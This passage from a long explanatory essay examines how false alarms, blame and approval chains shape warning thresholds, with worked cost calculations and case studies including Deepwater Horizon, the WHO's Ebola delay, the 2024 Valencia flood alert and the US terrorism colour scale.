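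Most of Trainor and colleagues' interviews followed a real tornado in the county, which may have made earlier false alarms seem less important. In Australia, Bushfire CRC's *Warning fatigue is not a myth* reports research by Brenda Mackie in which warning fatigue reduced people's attention to bushfire warnings. This fatigue was highest at the start of the fire season, when official warnings were only beginning, and then decreased. Mackie connected this to unofficial warnings, such as winter media reports about the season ahead, which a study that counted only official alerts would have missed.

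Laboratory experiments avoid most of these complications, which may be why they find larger effects. In the study by Manzey and colleagues, students made 100 decisions in about 13 minutes and knew exactly how often the alarms were wrong. A household may get only a few tornado warnings a year and never learn whether some of them were false alarms.

### When one person gets many alarms a day

The laboratory conditions are closer to those on a hospital ward. A nurse may look after several patients whose monitors sound whenever heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen crosses a set limit. A loose sensor or a brief change can set off an alarm that needs no treatment, and answering it takes the nurse away from another patient. The slower or missing responses that follow are usually called alarm fatigue. Distrust is one cause and lack of time is another, because even a nurse who trusted every alarm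 could not attend to two patients at once.

Security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's computers for attacks, have the same problem on a larger scale. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts came from real attacks. Analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alerts, skimming for those marked severe and relying too much on their software's severity scores. An attacker who knows these habits can try to trigger only the kinds of alerts that analysts don't read.

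Lack of time can justify a higher threshold even if trust never falls. Suppose a centre gets 10,000 alerts a day, one of which is real, and its analysts can investigate 500. If they choose at random, they have a 5% chance of catching the attack. Now suppose a higher threshold leaves 2,000 alerts but loses a fifth of the real ones. The chance of catching the attack rises to

0.8 × 500/2,000 = 20%

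The higher threshold helps here because it removes a larger share of the false alerts than of the real ones. If the analysts had time to investigate all 10,000 alerts, the higher threshold would only add misses.

### Adding lost trust to the cost rule

To include lost trust in the cost rule, the crew needs to know how much each ignored alert costs. Suppose, as before, that salting costs 1, ice on an unsalted road costs 200, and the original threshold is 0.5%. Suppose also that one alert in ten is real. The crew saves 1 by ignoring an alert but has a 10% chance of losing 200, so it loses 19 on average.

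Now suppose that each false alarm lowers the chance that the crew acts on the next alert by one percentage point. If trust then recovers fully, the false alarm has an extra cost of 1% of 19, or 0.19. If trust recovers slowly, the same false alarm also affects the alerts after that. Let *r* be the share of the damage that remains from one alert to the next. The total extra cost is

*T* = 19 × 0.01 / (1 − *r*)

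A false alarm now costs 1 + *T* and a miss still costs 199, so the new threshold is

(1 + *T*) / (200 + *T*)

| Damage remaining from one alert to the next | Extra cost of a false alarm | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.6% |
| Half | 0.38 | 0.7% |
| 90% | 1.9 | 1.4% |
| 98% | 9.5 | 5.0% |

The immediate loss of trust is the same in every row, but slow recovery raises the best threshold from 0.6% to 5%. These thresholds apply while the crew still acts on every alert. In the last row, repeated false alarms would eventually lead the crew to ignore about 45% of alerts. Each alert would then do less good, and the best threshold would rise to about 8%.

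If trust recovers with time, which row applies depends on the interval between alerts. Suppose half the damage fades every month. With one alert a year, almost none of the damage remains by the next alert, and the original threshold of 0.5% is still right. With one alert a day, about 98% of it remains.

Little evidence shows how fast trust recovers. In the earlier version of the road-salting task, some students saw 60 forecasts with large errors, then 60 better ones. Their average trust rose from 2.02 to 2.36 on a five-point scale, while students who saw the better forecasts first rated their trust in them at 2.86 on average. Mackie's bushfire research suggests that fatigue can fall within a season. Neither result gives a recovery rate that a warning service could use in the formula.

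The extra loss also depends on how useful the alerts are. If only one alert in 100 were real, the average loss from ignoring an alert would be just 1, and the threshold in the last row would be about 0.75% instead of 5%. Misses can damage trust too, but that makes little difference to the threshold here. The loss from a miss is already 199, so adding 10 for lost trust would lower the threshold in the last row only from 5.0% to 4.8%.

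Roulston and Smith's threshold of about 58% depends on the assumption that compliance rises in proportion to the threshold, so hardly anyone would act on a warning issued at a 1% probability. But the students in LeClerc and Joslyn's study followed the advice about equally at thresholds of 20% and 30%, and less at 40%.

### When the effect justifies a higher threshold

The case for a higher threshold is strongest when the same people receive frequent alerts, soon learn which were false and cannot check them. Hospital wards and security centres often meet the first two conditions, and heavy workloads can make checking impractical. They can measure the effect by recording whether staff respond more slowly or less often after a run of false alarms.

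Even if false alarms do reduce trust, that may not justify the misses that a higher threshold causes. The share of US tornadoes with advance warning fell from about two thirds in the mid-2000s to about half in 2013–16. If half the people who got a warning acted on it before the drop, two thirds of those warned would have to act after it to protect as many people.

That would require the false alarm ratio to fall by about 35 percentage points under Trainor and colleagues' estimate for any protective action, or by about 14 under their larger estimate for sheltering. The published national figures do not suggest a fall of either size. The ratio was 76% in 2003, Trainor and colleagues give 74% for a later five-year period, and *Cry Wolf Effect?* gives an average of 75%. This rough comparison leaves out a separate benefit of fewer false alarms, the time people save by not sheltering unnecessarily.

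Some organisations assert the effect without evidence from their own setting. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says research has shown that people take less protective action over time against hazards with a high false alarm ratio, but the tornado studies disagree about this. The claim is weaker still for rare alerts, because people may not receive enough false alarms to learn from them. Someone can live near a nuclear plant for decades without hearing an order to evacuate. The claim is also weak when the recipient has a legal duty to investigate every report, although too many reports can still overload the staff. Officials may fear false alarms for reasons of their own, but those reasons are not evidence that the public will ignore the next warning.

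## Why do organisations warn later than their own rules require?

An alert threshold that is right for society can be bad for the person who has to give the alert. An official who evacuates a town when no flood comes may face ridicule or lose their job. If the official does not order an evacuation and the flood comes, most of the harm falls on other people. An official can therefore agree with the rule and still wait for more evidence than it requires.

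### How blame moves the threshold

Suppose a missed flood does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. Society's break-even probability, above which warning does less expected harm than staying silent, is then 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The official bears neither harm, but the public blames the official for both errors. If it blames the official equally for each, the official's own break-even probability is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%.

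When the chance of a flood is 30%, society's expected loss is 0.3 × 99 = 29.7 if the official stays silent and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 if the official issues an alert. But the official is more likely to be blamed after an alert (70%) than after silence (30%), and so stays silent.

Everybody notices a false alarm, whereas after a flood the official can often argue that nobody could have known. This raises the threshold further.

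| How people blame the official | Official's threshold |
|---|---|
| 99 times as much for a miss as for a false alarm | 1% |
| 9 times as much for a miss | 10% |
| Equally | 50% |
| Equally, but the official escapes blame for half of all misses | 67% |

Blame can also lower the threshold too far. An official who risks prison for a miss and hears no complaints about false alarms will warn too often.

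An organisation that warns at a probability of 50% instead of 1% has to wait for the odds to rise 99-fold. At the road station, where a blocked drain raises the average reading by one standard deviation, this takes about nine more half-hourly readings, or more than four and a half hours.

People seem to fear this kind of blame. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. In one, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus and could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine. On a seven-point scale, their willingness to warn averaged 4.56 if the public would know their names and 5.25 if they could stay anonymous. The difference is moderate, and the decisions were imagined. But the fear has some basis, because in another study judges and lawyers considered a warning less justified when the danger did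 not materialise.

Benoît and Dubra (2007) argue in *The Problem of Prevention* that elected officials also have a rational incentive to underinvest in preventing unlikely disasters, because such disasters will probably not happen during their term. A flood with a 1% chance each year has a 96% chance of not happening in four years.

### Warnings between people who want different things

A warning often passes from the person who sees the signal to a superior, and from the superior to the public. At each step, the two sides may disagree about how probable the danger must be before the receiver acts. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender faces no direct penalty for sending it and the receiver cannot check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such messages generally carry less information the more the two sides' interests differ.

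Suppose a shepherd can tell how likely a wolf is, and the neighbours cannot. Both count coming to help as a loss of 1, but the shepherd counts an attack as a loss of 100 and the neighbours count it as 10. (These ratios come from a comment on the LessWrong post *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*.) The shepherd therefore wants help whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%, while the neighbours want to come only when it is above 10%.

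In every 100 risky nights, the chance of a wolf is 3% on 90 of them and 30% on the other 10. If the neighbours believed every call, the shepherd would call on all 100. The neighbours know this, so a call tells them only that the night is risky, and the average chance of a wolf on a risky night is

0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 30% = 5.7%

This is below 10%, so they never come, even on the nights when both sides would want them to.

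The shepherd would do better with a binding promise about when to call. Economists call choosing such a policy "information design" or "Bayesian persuasion". The shepherd could promise to call on the 10 most dangerous nights and on 28 of the others, chosen at random. After a call, the average chance of a wolf would be just over 10%, and the neighbours would come every time. The shepherd can't promise more than 38 calls, because one more would bring the average below 10% and the neighbours would stop coming at all.

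Few warning services can bind themselves like this, but most need people to believe their next warning. *Persuasion for the Long-Run* (Best and Quigley, 2016) studies a sender who deals with a series of listeners, who can partly check the sender's past honesty. In this setting, concern for future credibility worked as well as a binding promise only if the best policy to promise was an honest one. The shepherd's policy deliberately mixes moderate risks with serious ones, so reputation alone would not fully support it.

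An official who fears blame for false alarms creates the opposite problem. If the official warns only when the risk is above 50%, silence means only that the risk is no higher than that, but residents who don't know the threshold may think they are safe.

*Warning Against Recurring Risks*, by Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang, shows that even an agency without this fear may withhold warnings. The paper uses a model developed with the World Health Organization (WHO) in mind, in which an agency privately receives early information about a series of threats. For each threat, the agency chooses what to tell a stakeholder, such as a government, which then decides whether to take precautions. The agency wants a suitable response to the current threat, but it also wants to protect its reputation with the stakeholder for having accurate information.

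| Agency's reputation | Best policy for the agency |
|---|---|
| Low | Sometimes play down the threat, and do so more as reputation improves |
| Moderate | Disclose everything it knows |
| High | Sometimes exaggerate the threat, and do so more as reputation worsens |

A distrusted agency may delay a warning because it would get little response anyway, so the agency loses little by keeping quiet and avoids another false alarm. A trusted agency can overstate a moderate threat and still get people to act. The model is a theoretical argument, not a test on real warnings, but it offers a way to explain some late warnings without assuming that officials are selfish.

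### How chains of approval lose warnings

Inside an organisation, several people may have to approve a warning. If four levels each pass on 90% of true signals, the share that gets through is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66%

The organisation loses a third of its real warnings even though each level makes few mistakes. The delays also add up. If each of the four levels takes half an hour, the alert goes out two hours late. And since any level can stop the warning, the most reluctant person sets the threshold. If the four levels require probabilities of 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, no warning goes out unless the probability is at least 50%.

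A chain also removes false signals. If each of four levels passes on half of them, only about 6% reach the top. This filtering may justify the lost warnings when the decision is hard to reverse and there are weeks to make it, but not when the decision is urgent, as when a river is rising.

The 66% figure applies if the levels make their mistakes independently. If all four would dismiss the same signals, 90% of true warnings would get through, but the extra levels would add little protection against false ones. More levels can also make each person less careful, as Benoît and Dubra argue backup safety measures can. If each of the four levels relied on the others and passed on only 80% of true signals, 41% would get through.

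The staff who have seen the evidence also have different concerns from the leaders who answer for the organisation. At OpenAI, for example, some employees wanted to tell the police about a user, but the company's leaders decided against it.

### The general alarm on Deepwater Horizon

Deepwater Horizon was an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico that Transocean owned and operated for BP. Eleven of the 126 people on board died on 20 April 2010.

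| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 8:50 p.m. | Oil and gas probably begin to enter the well |
| 9:38 | They pass the blowout preventer, a set of valves on the seabed |
| About 9:40 | Drilling mud bursts out onto the rig |
| About 9:50 | Gas alarms appear on the bridge, and the first explosion follows |
| After the explosions | A bridge officer sounds the general alarm |

*Deepwater Horizon's Final Hours* (Barstow, Rohde and Saul, 2010) reports that an officer on the rig had learned to sound the general alarm at once if two or more sensors detected gas. When as many as 20 sensors were detecting gas, she instead pressed buttons to acknowledge their alarms. She later testified that there was "a lot to take in".

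Fear of false alarms had affected the system long before that night. It was designed to sound the general alarm automatically at high gas levels, but Transocean had set it so that a person had to sound the alarm. Mike Williams, the electronics technician who maintained the system, testified that managers did not want false alarms to wake people at 3 a.m. *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) reports that he had complained repeatedly, most recently three days before the explosion.

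Transocean disputed this account. In a statement quoted in Fox News' *Rig worker*, it denied that the setting was an oversight or a matter of convenience, and argued that too many false alarms can be a safety risk. It also released part of an inspection report from that April, which found no gas detectors "inhibited" (set to give no audible alarm) except those being serviced, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*. Even inhibited detectors still reported to the bridge, as gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* points out. The bridge crew had plenty of gas readings, but one of them still had to press a button to sound the general alarm.

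Missing information explains part of the delay. Barstow and colleagues count nine minutes between the eruption of mud and the first explosion. But the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion* (2011) places the gas alarms, a call from the drilling crew and the explosion at about 9:50, so the bridge may have had far less than nine minutes' warning. For most of those nine minutes, the people who knew about the blowout were fighting it and had not told the bridge.

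Authority was also unclear. A clerical error in the rig's registration had given it two commanders, the offshore installation manager during drilling and the captain in an emergency. The operations manual gave the job of sounding the general alarm to the installation manager, but the bridge officer believed it was hers. Nobody had trained the bridge crew to decide when gas alarms justified shutting down the engines, which could ignite the gas. After the explosions, the captain asked the manager's permission to disconnect the rig from the well, although a subordinate had already pressed the button. The chief engineer recalled the captain screaming at the bridge officer for sending a distress signal.

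The Coast Guard also suggests that a visit by BP and Transocean executives contributed, because the tour kept senior staff away from the drilling floor. According to WBUR's *Worker* (2010), Williams thought a fully working system would probably have sounded before the explosion. An earlier alarm might have helped people in their cabins or in the engine rooms, but it would have given the crew on the drilling floor no new information.

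### The WHO in 2009 and 2014

In April 2009 the WHO declared swine flu a public health emergency of international concern, its highest formal alert, and in June it declared a pandemic. The virus had spread around the world, so the pandemic declaration was not a false alarm, but the illness was milder than many experts had feared. Critics accused the WHO of exaggerating. An international review in 2011 found no evidence of wrongdoing, but noted that the WHO had no consistent way to measure severity. Its pandemic threshold depended on how far a virus had spread, while the public expected it to reflect how dangerous it was.

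The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman's *Pandemic Flu and Other Infectious Diseases Index* describes two false alarms that followed, over another bird flu and the respiratory disease MERS. Ebola then broke out in West Africa. Internal WHO documents obtained by the Associated Press show that officials discussed declaring an emergency two months before they did.

| Date in 2014 | Event |
|---|---|
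| 4–5 June | Senior staff in Africa raise the idea, and a WHO director replies that it would be a "last resort" |
| 10 June | A memo warns the head of the WHO, Margaret Chan, that affected countries could see a declaration as a "hostile act" |
| 9 July | The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention activates its emergency centre |
| Late July | A man dying of Ebola flies from Liberia to Nigeria |
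| 8 August | The WHO declares an emergency, with nearly 1,000 people dead |

The officials worried that a declaration could anger the affected countries, damage their economies or disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca, according to CBS News' *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*. A correct declaration would have had the same effects as a false alarm, so in the cost rule these worries raise the cost of acting, C. The officials were weighing that cost against a loss that fell mainly on other people.

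The WHO denied that politics had played any part, according to the headline of CTV News' *Politics played no role in Ebola emergency declaration*. It has admitted acting too slowly but blamed the unprecedented spread of the virus, a lack of resources and poor local intelligence, according to the South China Morning Post's *Alert over Ebola was delayed 2 months*. Chan said that the first sign of a possible global emergency was the flight to Nigeria. Missing information cannot explain the whole delay. CIDRAP's *Documents shed new light on WHO's slow Ebola response* notes that by June the outbreak was already the deadliest Ebola outbreak on record, and the documents show that senior officials knew how serious it was. An independent panel that the WHO commissioned concluded in 2015 that the delay was unjustifiable.

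The rules clearly give the head of the WHO the authority to make the declaration, after taking advice from an expert committee. But the WHO depends on its member states for money, access and reports of outbreaks, and the June memo warned that even convening the committee might cause offence.

The case is weak evidence for Alizamir and colleagues' model. The agency held back after critics had accused it of exaggerating, which fits the model's low-reputation result, but the documents give other reasons for the delay.

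If cases doubled every month, a two-month delay would let the outbreak grow fourfold. A declaration mainly puts pressure on governments and mobilises foreign aid, so an earlier one would have helped only if governments had responded.

Governments face a similar conflict when they decide whether to report an outbreak to the WHO. Suppose reporting costs a country 10 in lost trade, and an uncontrolled outbreak would cost it 50 and the rest of the world 450. If an early report would prevent all of that loss, the world's threshold is 10/500, or 2%, but the country's is 10/50, or 20%. Aid worth 5 to any country that reports would lower the country's threshold to 10%. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Laxminarayan and Malani, 2006) uses game theory to examine such incentives, including medical assistance.

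### The phone alert in Valencia

On 29 October 2024, floods killed about 230 people in the Spanish province of Valencia. The regional government could send an Es-Alert, a warning that appears on every mobile phone in a chosen area.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:36 a.m. | The national weather agency has a red alert in force |
| Midday | The regional president, Carlos Mazón, tells reporters that the storm should weaken by about 6 p.m. |
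| 5:00 p.m. | The emergency committee convenes |
| 5:45 | A senior emergency official, Jorge Suárez, reads out a draft alert telling people to move to higher ground |
| 6:00 | The regional minister in charge, Salomé Pradas, suspends the meeting to consider the options |
| 6:38 | A technician emails a draft telling people to stay at home |
| 7:08 | "Stay at home" becomes "avoid travel" |
| 8:11 | Phones receive the alert |

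The morning entries come from RTVE's *La jueza de la dana pide al Tribunal Superior de Justicia valenciano* (2026), and the rest from an investigating judge's account. *¿Qué pasó con el Es_Alert?* (Ferrer, 2026) summarises the judge's ruling, which calls the alert late and wrong. Almost two and a half hours passed between the first draft and the alert. The technician who sent it was working from home and took 2 minutes and 36 seconds to cancel an earlier message in Spanish and English and to approve and send the final one.

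By the judge's account, most of the delay came from a dispute over what to tell people to do. The head of the provincial fire service disliked the first draft. Pradas thought "stay at home" sounded like an order and doubted that it was legal, although Suárez assured her that it was. She left the room to take legal advice, but the government's lawyers have no record of a consultation. Mazón's chief of staff told her confining the whole province would be outrageous. *La causa de la dana estrecha el cerco sobre Mazón* (Ballester, 2026) adds that officials also spent time replacing words that seemed too Catalan, which emerged after Suárez's testimony.

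The officials seem to have feared an excessive order more than a false alarm. But the first draft did not confine anyone, and they could have sent it while they argued about stronger measures.

The regional government argues that it lacked information because the river authority failed for about two and a half hours to report the rising water in the Poyo ravine. The judge considers that forecasters had predicted the storm days ahead and that the committee had enough time to act, though not much. Some people around Utiel and Requena had died before the committee met, so even the first draft came too late for them.

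Responsibility for the alert is also in dispute. Pradas told the court that technicians were in charge of writing and sending it, but recordings show her dictating parts of the text, and witnesses said she insisted on seeing it first. Levante-EMV's *La jueza de la dana de València pide investigar a Mazón* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the judge described a chain of negligence from Pradas's deputy, Emilio Argüeso, through Pradas to Mazón. The judge asked the regional high court to investigate Mazón, but it refused.

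In October 2026 the judge found clear signs that deaths in the district of La Torre could have been avoided, and ordered more evidence (Europa Press, *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"*, 2026). Two years after the flood, Pradas and Argüeso were still under investigation, and the court had not decided whether anyone was criminally responsible (Infobae, *Dos años después de la DANA, la Justicia aún busca respuestas*, 2026).

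### Fixed triggers or discretion?

A fixed trigger makes officials less likely to be blamed for a false alarm, because they can point to the rule they followed. Nuclear inspectors, for example, do not mark a manager down for a false alarm if the manager followed the plant's action levels. However, a rule relies only on the few signs its authors chose in advance, while an expert can consider all the available evidence.

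The choice therefore depends on whether the expert's better evidence makes up for a worse threshold. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 cases are real, and that a miss does 99 units of harm and a false alarm does 1. The fixed rule relies on the weaker sensor from the road-ice example, whose average reading is two standard deviations higher when ice is coming than when it is not. The expert's evidence is as good as readings from a sensor with a gap of three standard deviations.

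| Who decides | Real events caught | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, alerting above 1% | 84 | about 1,570 | about 3,100 |
| Expert who waits for 50% | 49 | about 12 | about 5,100 |
| Expert who alerts above 1% | 93 | about 660 | about 1,300 |

An expert who used society's threshold would easily do best, but one who fears both kinds of blame equally would do worse than the crude rule. With these figures, discretion is better than the rule as long as the expert's threshold stays below about 17%.

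A written trigger is not enough if someone can hesitate to apply it. Deepwater Horizon had a simple rule, based on two gas detectors going off, but a person still had to press the button to sound the alarm. The WHO's criteria for declaring an emergency have no numerical trigger, and in Valencia a red weather alert did not automatically send a phone alert. Transocean's handbook on blowouts contained both instructions to act rapidly and warnings against overreacting. After reading all of it, the chief counsel of the presidential commission on the disaster could not tell how bad a situation had to be before the crew should act fast.

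Officials sometimes defend discretion over when to warn by saying that an early warning could cause panic. *Panics and Early Warnings* (Basak and Zhou, 2025) examines crises that panic itself can cause, such as bank runs. In its model, a policy of promptly announcing any impending disaster prevents panic, because people do best to wait for the alert and then follow it. This requires people to trust that the alert will come in time, which is hard if officials can withhold it.

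Rules can also be wrong, like the nuclear action levels that were higher than the plant's monitors could display, and nobody can list every kind of emergency in advance. An organisation can allow for this by letting staff warn before the trigger is reached but not wait beyond it. That suits officials who tend to wait too long, but it would not restrain those who warn too often because they fear prosecution for failing to warn. The Valencia case may give some Spanish officials that fear.

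## Which designs can reduce false alarms without delaying warnings?

An organisation can often reduce false alarms without raising its alert threshold. It can change how it collects evidence, what each alert triggers, or how easily people can withdraw an alert. These designs also have drawbacks, and there is little evidence for some of them.

### Two-stage screening

In two-stage screening, every case gets a sensitive first test, and only those that test positive get a stricter second one. An alert goes out only if both tests are positive. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article about tests for neglected tropical diseases, gives HIV testing as the best-known example. Since few cases reach the second test, it can be slower and more expensive than the first.

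Suppose the road station's first sensor has a 99% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate, and a second, independent sensor has rates of 95% and 2%. As before, ice forms after 1 in 1,000 checks.

| | Ice follows | No ice follows | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All checks | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| First test positive | 99 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Both tests positive | 94 | 100 | 48% |

The second test removes 98% of the false alarms, but the crew misses about five more of the 100 cases of ice and has to wait for the second result.

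If salting costs 1 and ice on an unsalted road costs 200, acting on the first test alone costs about 5,300 in total. Requiring both tests costs about 1,400, plus the cost of running the second test 5,094 times. The second test is worth running if each use costs less than about three quarters of a salting trip. About one in 990 of the cases where the second test is negative still ends in ice, so if ice cost more than 990 times as much as salting, the crew should salt after the first positive result.

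A second test that takes half an hour is also useless if the road freezes in 20 minutes. The crew can recover some of that time by loading the truck while the test runs.

### When both tests make the same mistakes

The 48% figure depends on the tests being independent, meaning that the second is no more likely to be wrong when the first is wrong. Two sensors in the same shaded dip would not be independent, because one cold patch could cause errors in both. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that researchers commonly assume independence, and that manufacturers typically don't report how their tests' results depend on each other.

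*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of an infection in sheep, gives formulas that allow for this dependence. In terms of false alarm rates, the formula is

combined rate = first rate × second rate + covariance

The covariance measures how much the tests' errors overlap, and is zero if the tests are independent. It can be at most 0.019 here, under the limits in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*. At that maximum, the combined false alarm rate would be 2% instead of 0.1%, and the first test would remove none of the second test's false alarms.

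| Share of the first test's false alarms that the second wrongly confirms | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 100 | 48% |
| 6% | 300 | 24% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 40% (the maximum) | 2,000 | 5% |

Even a small overlap between the two tests' false alarms removes much of the benefit of adding the second test. The crew can measure the overlap by running the second test on a sample of the first test's past false alarms.

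Two tests can also give different results for a real case. A PCR test for COVID-19 detects the virus, while antibodies can take weeks to appear, and by then the PCR test is often negative. A clinic that required both tests to be positive would miss many people who had been infected. A good second test detects a different sign of the danger that is present at the same time as the first.

### Graded alerts

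If there is only one alert level, the evidence for an alert has to be strong enough to justify the highest-cost action that follows it. Graded alerts give each action its own threshold, so low-cost, reversible steps can start before there is enough evidence for the others. The cost rule then justifies a step when the probability exceeds the step's added cost divided by the further loss it prevents.

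| Step | Added cost | Further loss prevented | Take the step above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on a warning sign | 0.02 | 20 | 0.1% |
| Salt the road | 1 | 160 | 0.6% |
| Close the road | 10 | 20 | 50% |

An early step can also make it safer to wait. In the riverside warehouse example, the chance of a flood is 10%. If moving the stock tomorrow would save only half of it, waiting costs 1.1 on average, compared with 1 for moving it today. If the owner can spend 0.1 to put vans on standby, and so save 90% of the stock tomorrow, the average cost of preparing and then waiting is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. This is the cheapest choice on average for any flood probability between about 1% and 30%. The same principle applies to the four nuclear emergency classes.

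A likelihood alarm shows how likely an event is, for example with amber for a possible event and red for a probable one. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such alarms on volunteers who did a tracking task while also watching a set of numbers for a signal. The alarms used colour or synthetic speech to indicate how likely a signal was, and they could improve performance on both tasks without necessarily demanding more attention. LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting students also made better decisions when they saw the probability of freezing as well as the advice. In both experiments, each level or number had a definite meaning, which is hard to maintain outside a laboratory.

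### The US colour-coded terrorism scale

In March 2002 the US government introduced a five-level public scale of terrorist threat, from green (low) to red (severe). In *Color Bind* (2007), Shapiro and Cohen explain why the scale failed. The directive that created it never defined a "high" or "severe" risk, although a government plan from January 2001 had described the intelligence that would trigger each of that plan's own threat levels. The scale also combined the probability of an attack with its seriousness, so the same colour could mean a likely small attack or an unlikely large one.

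Local officials had to pay for extra security without knowing what they were guarding against. Police in Phoenix worked twelve-hour shifts during the first orange alert, but not during later ones. In 2003 polls, most Americans could name the current level, but only 9% said they had changed their daily routine because of an alert.

The level also rose more easily than it fell. By mid-2007 it had gone up to orange eight times and had never dropped below yellow, the middle level. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Panel to Homeland Security*, officials had a political reason not to lower it, because opponents could blame whoever had approved a reduction if an attack followed. Officials lowered the level in February 2003 partly so that, when the Iraq war began, they could raise it again without reaching red. In the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held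 on September 15, 2009* (2009), a task force reported that the scale had no proper system for lowering the level. The task force wanted anyone who favoured keeping a raised level to have to justify it.

The replacement, introduced in 2011, had two kinds of alert, "elevated" and "imminent". Each would expire after two weeks unless intelligence agencies found that the threat remained high, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Homeland Security scrapping color-coded alert system* (2011). Expiry dates kept alerts from continuing indefinitely, but the new threshold was so high that officials issued none. The Department of Homeland Security's *Update to the National Terrorism Advisory System* acknowledges that the department had never issued an alert under the new system. CBS News (2015) reports that officials considered one that year but decided they lacked enough specific information. The department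 then added a lower tier, the "bulletin", for general threats.

Even the lower tier depends on someone deciding to use it. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the department warned police forces about possible lone attackers and cyberattacks. Newsmax's *Cities Heighten Security Protocols Amid Internal DHS Alert* (2026) reports that it had issued no public bulletin by 2 March and that the last one had expired the previous September. HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026) says nobody was updating the public alert website because its funding had lapsed. Warning only the police may have been reasonable, since the department thought a large physical attack unlikely, but residents could not tell whether it had decided against a public warning or the website was simply unattended.

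Shapiro and Cohen propose that the federal government agree in advance with local governments and companies on what each alert level requires. Negotiating these agreements takes time, but they give each alert level a practical meaning.

### Automatic notification of listed events

Some events are so dangerous that waiting to measure the harm makes little sense. The International Health Regulations legally require the WHO's member states to report even one confirmed case of certain diseases, including smallpox, SARS and new types of human influenza. The country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event.

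Other events require a report if officials judge that at least two of these criteria are met: the effect on public health is serious, the event is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk of international spread, and there is a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions.

Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, tested the four questions on 175 past events. An investigator answered them for each event using only information available at the time. Three experts who did not know these answers then judged, with hindsight, which events had been of international concern.

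| | Of international concern | Not of international concern |
|---|---|---|
| Report required | 44 | 80 |
| No report required | 2 | 49 |

The questions required reports of 96% of the important events, but also of 62% of the others. A positive result raised the probability that an event was important only from 26% to 35%. This is acceptable for a first stage, because a report only prompts the WHO to look more closely. Edelstein and colleagues also thought the low accuracy was tolerable while countries sent few reports, but warned that it could become a problem if they sent more.

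The investigator and the experts disagreed most on the vaguest questions. They agreed about seriousness in only half the events, but about travel and trade restrictions in 96%. A fixed list of diseases avoids these judgements, because a laboratory can confirm smallpox without anyone predicting how far it will spread. However, a list cannot include a disease that nobody has seen before. The study also could not test whether governments would actually send the reports, given that reporting can reduce their trade.

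In June 2024, the WHO's member states added a "pandemic emergency" level above the existing international emergency. It applies to a communicable disease that is, or is at high risk of, spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, and that requires stronger international coordination. The amendments took effect in September 2025, although the United States had rejected them. Unlike the WHO's pandemic threshold in 2009, the new level's criteria include severity. Because the new level sits above the existing emergency, it does not make the first declaration come sooner.

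### Adding up small incidents

A series of minor faults can reveal a serious weakness even if no single fault justifies an alert. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, requires them to consider such faults together. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), recurring incidents count as one major incident if

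- at least two occurred within six months
- they have the same apparent root cause
- together they meet the criteria for a major incident.

Suppose a bank's payment service fails twice in three months because of the same software fault. Each failure lasts 80 minutes and affects 60,000 customers. Neither failure alone exceeds the reporting limits of two hours of downtime or 100,000 customers, but together they exceed both, so the bank has to report them.

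This resembles CUSUM, which adds up readings that mean little individually, but it also requires the incidents to share a cause. How broadly firms define a shared cause affects how often unrelated incidents match. If a firm sorts five unrelated incidents into 20 equally likely categories, there is a 42% chance that at least two will match by coincidence. With 200 narrower categories, the chance falls to 5%, but the firm may overlook real connections. Requiring the incidents to be serious when combined filters out some of the coincidences.

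Aggregation is also slow, because firms only have to check for recurring incidents once a month, and finding the root cause can take longer. The regulation avoids this delay where the danger is greatest by always treating malicious access to systems that support critical functions as a major incident.

The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 major incidents in the first year. Two thirds caused little or no disruption to customers and transactions. The authorities see this as a sign that firms detected and contained problems well. The banking lobby group AFME argues in *DORA Incident Reporting* (2026) that the thresholds are only loosely related to actual harm, and that the figures leave out the work of checking incidents that turn out not to need a report. Banks have an interest in reporting less, but both explanations could be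 partly right. The count includes only what firms reported, so it is not enough to decide between them.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) borrows both the health regulations' list and DORA's aggregation rule for its proposed AI incident criteria.

### Escalation unless someone clears the case

Under default escalation, a case goes to the next level after a deadline unless someone has examined it and recorded a reason to close it. In most organisations, by contrast, a warning goes no further if nobody acts on it.

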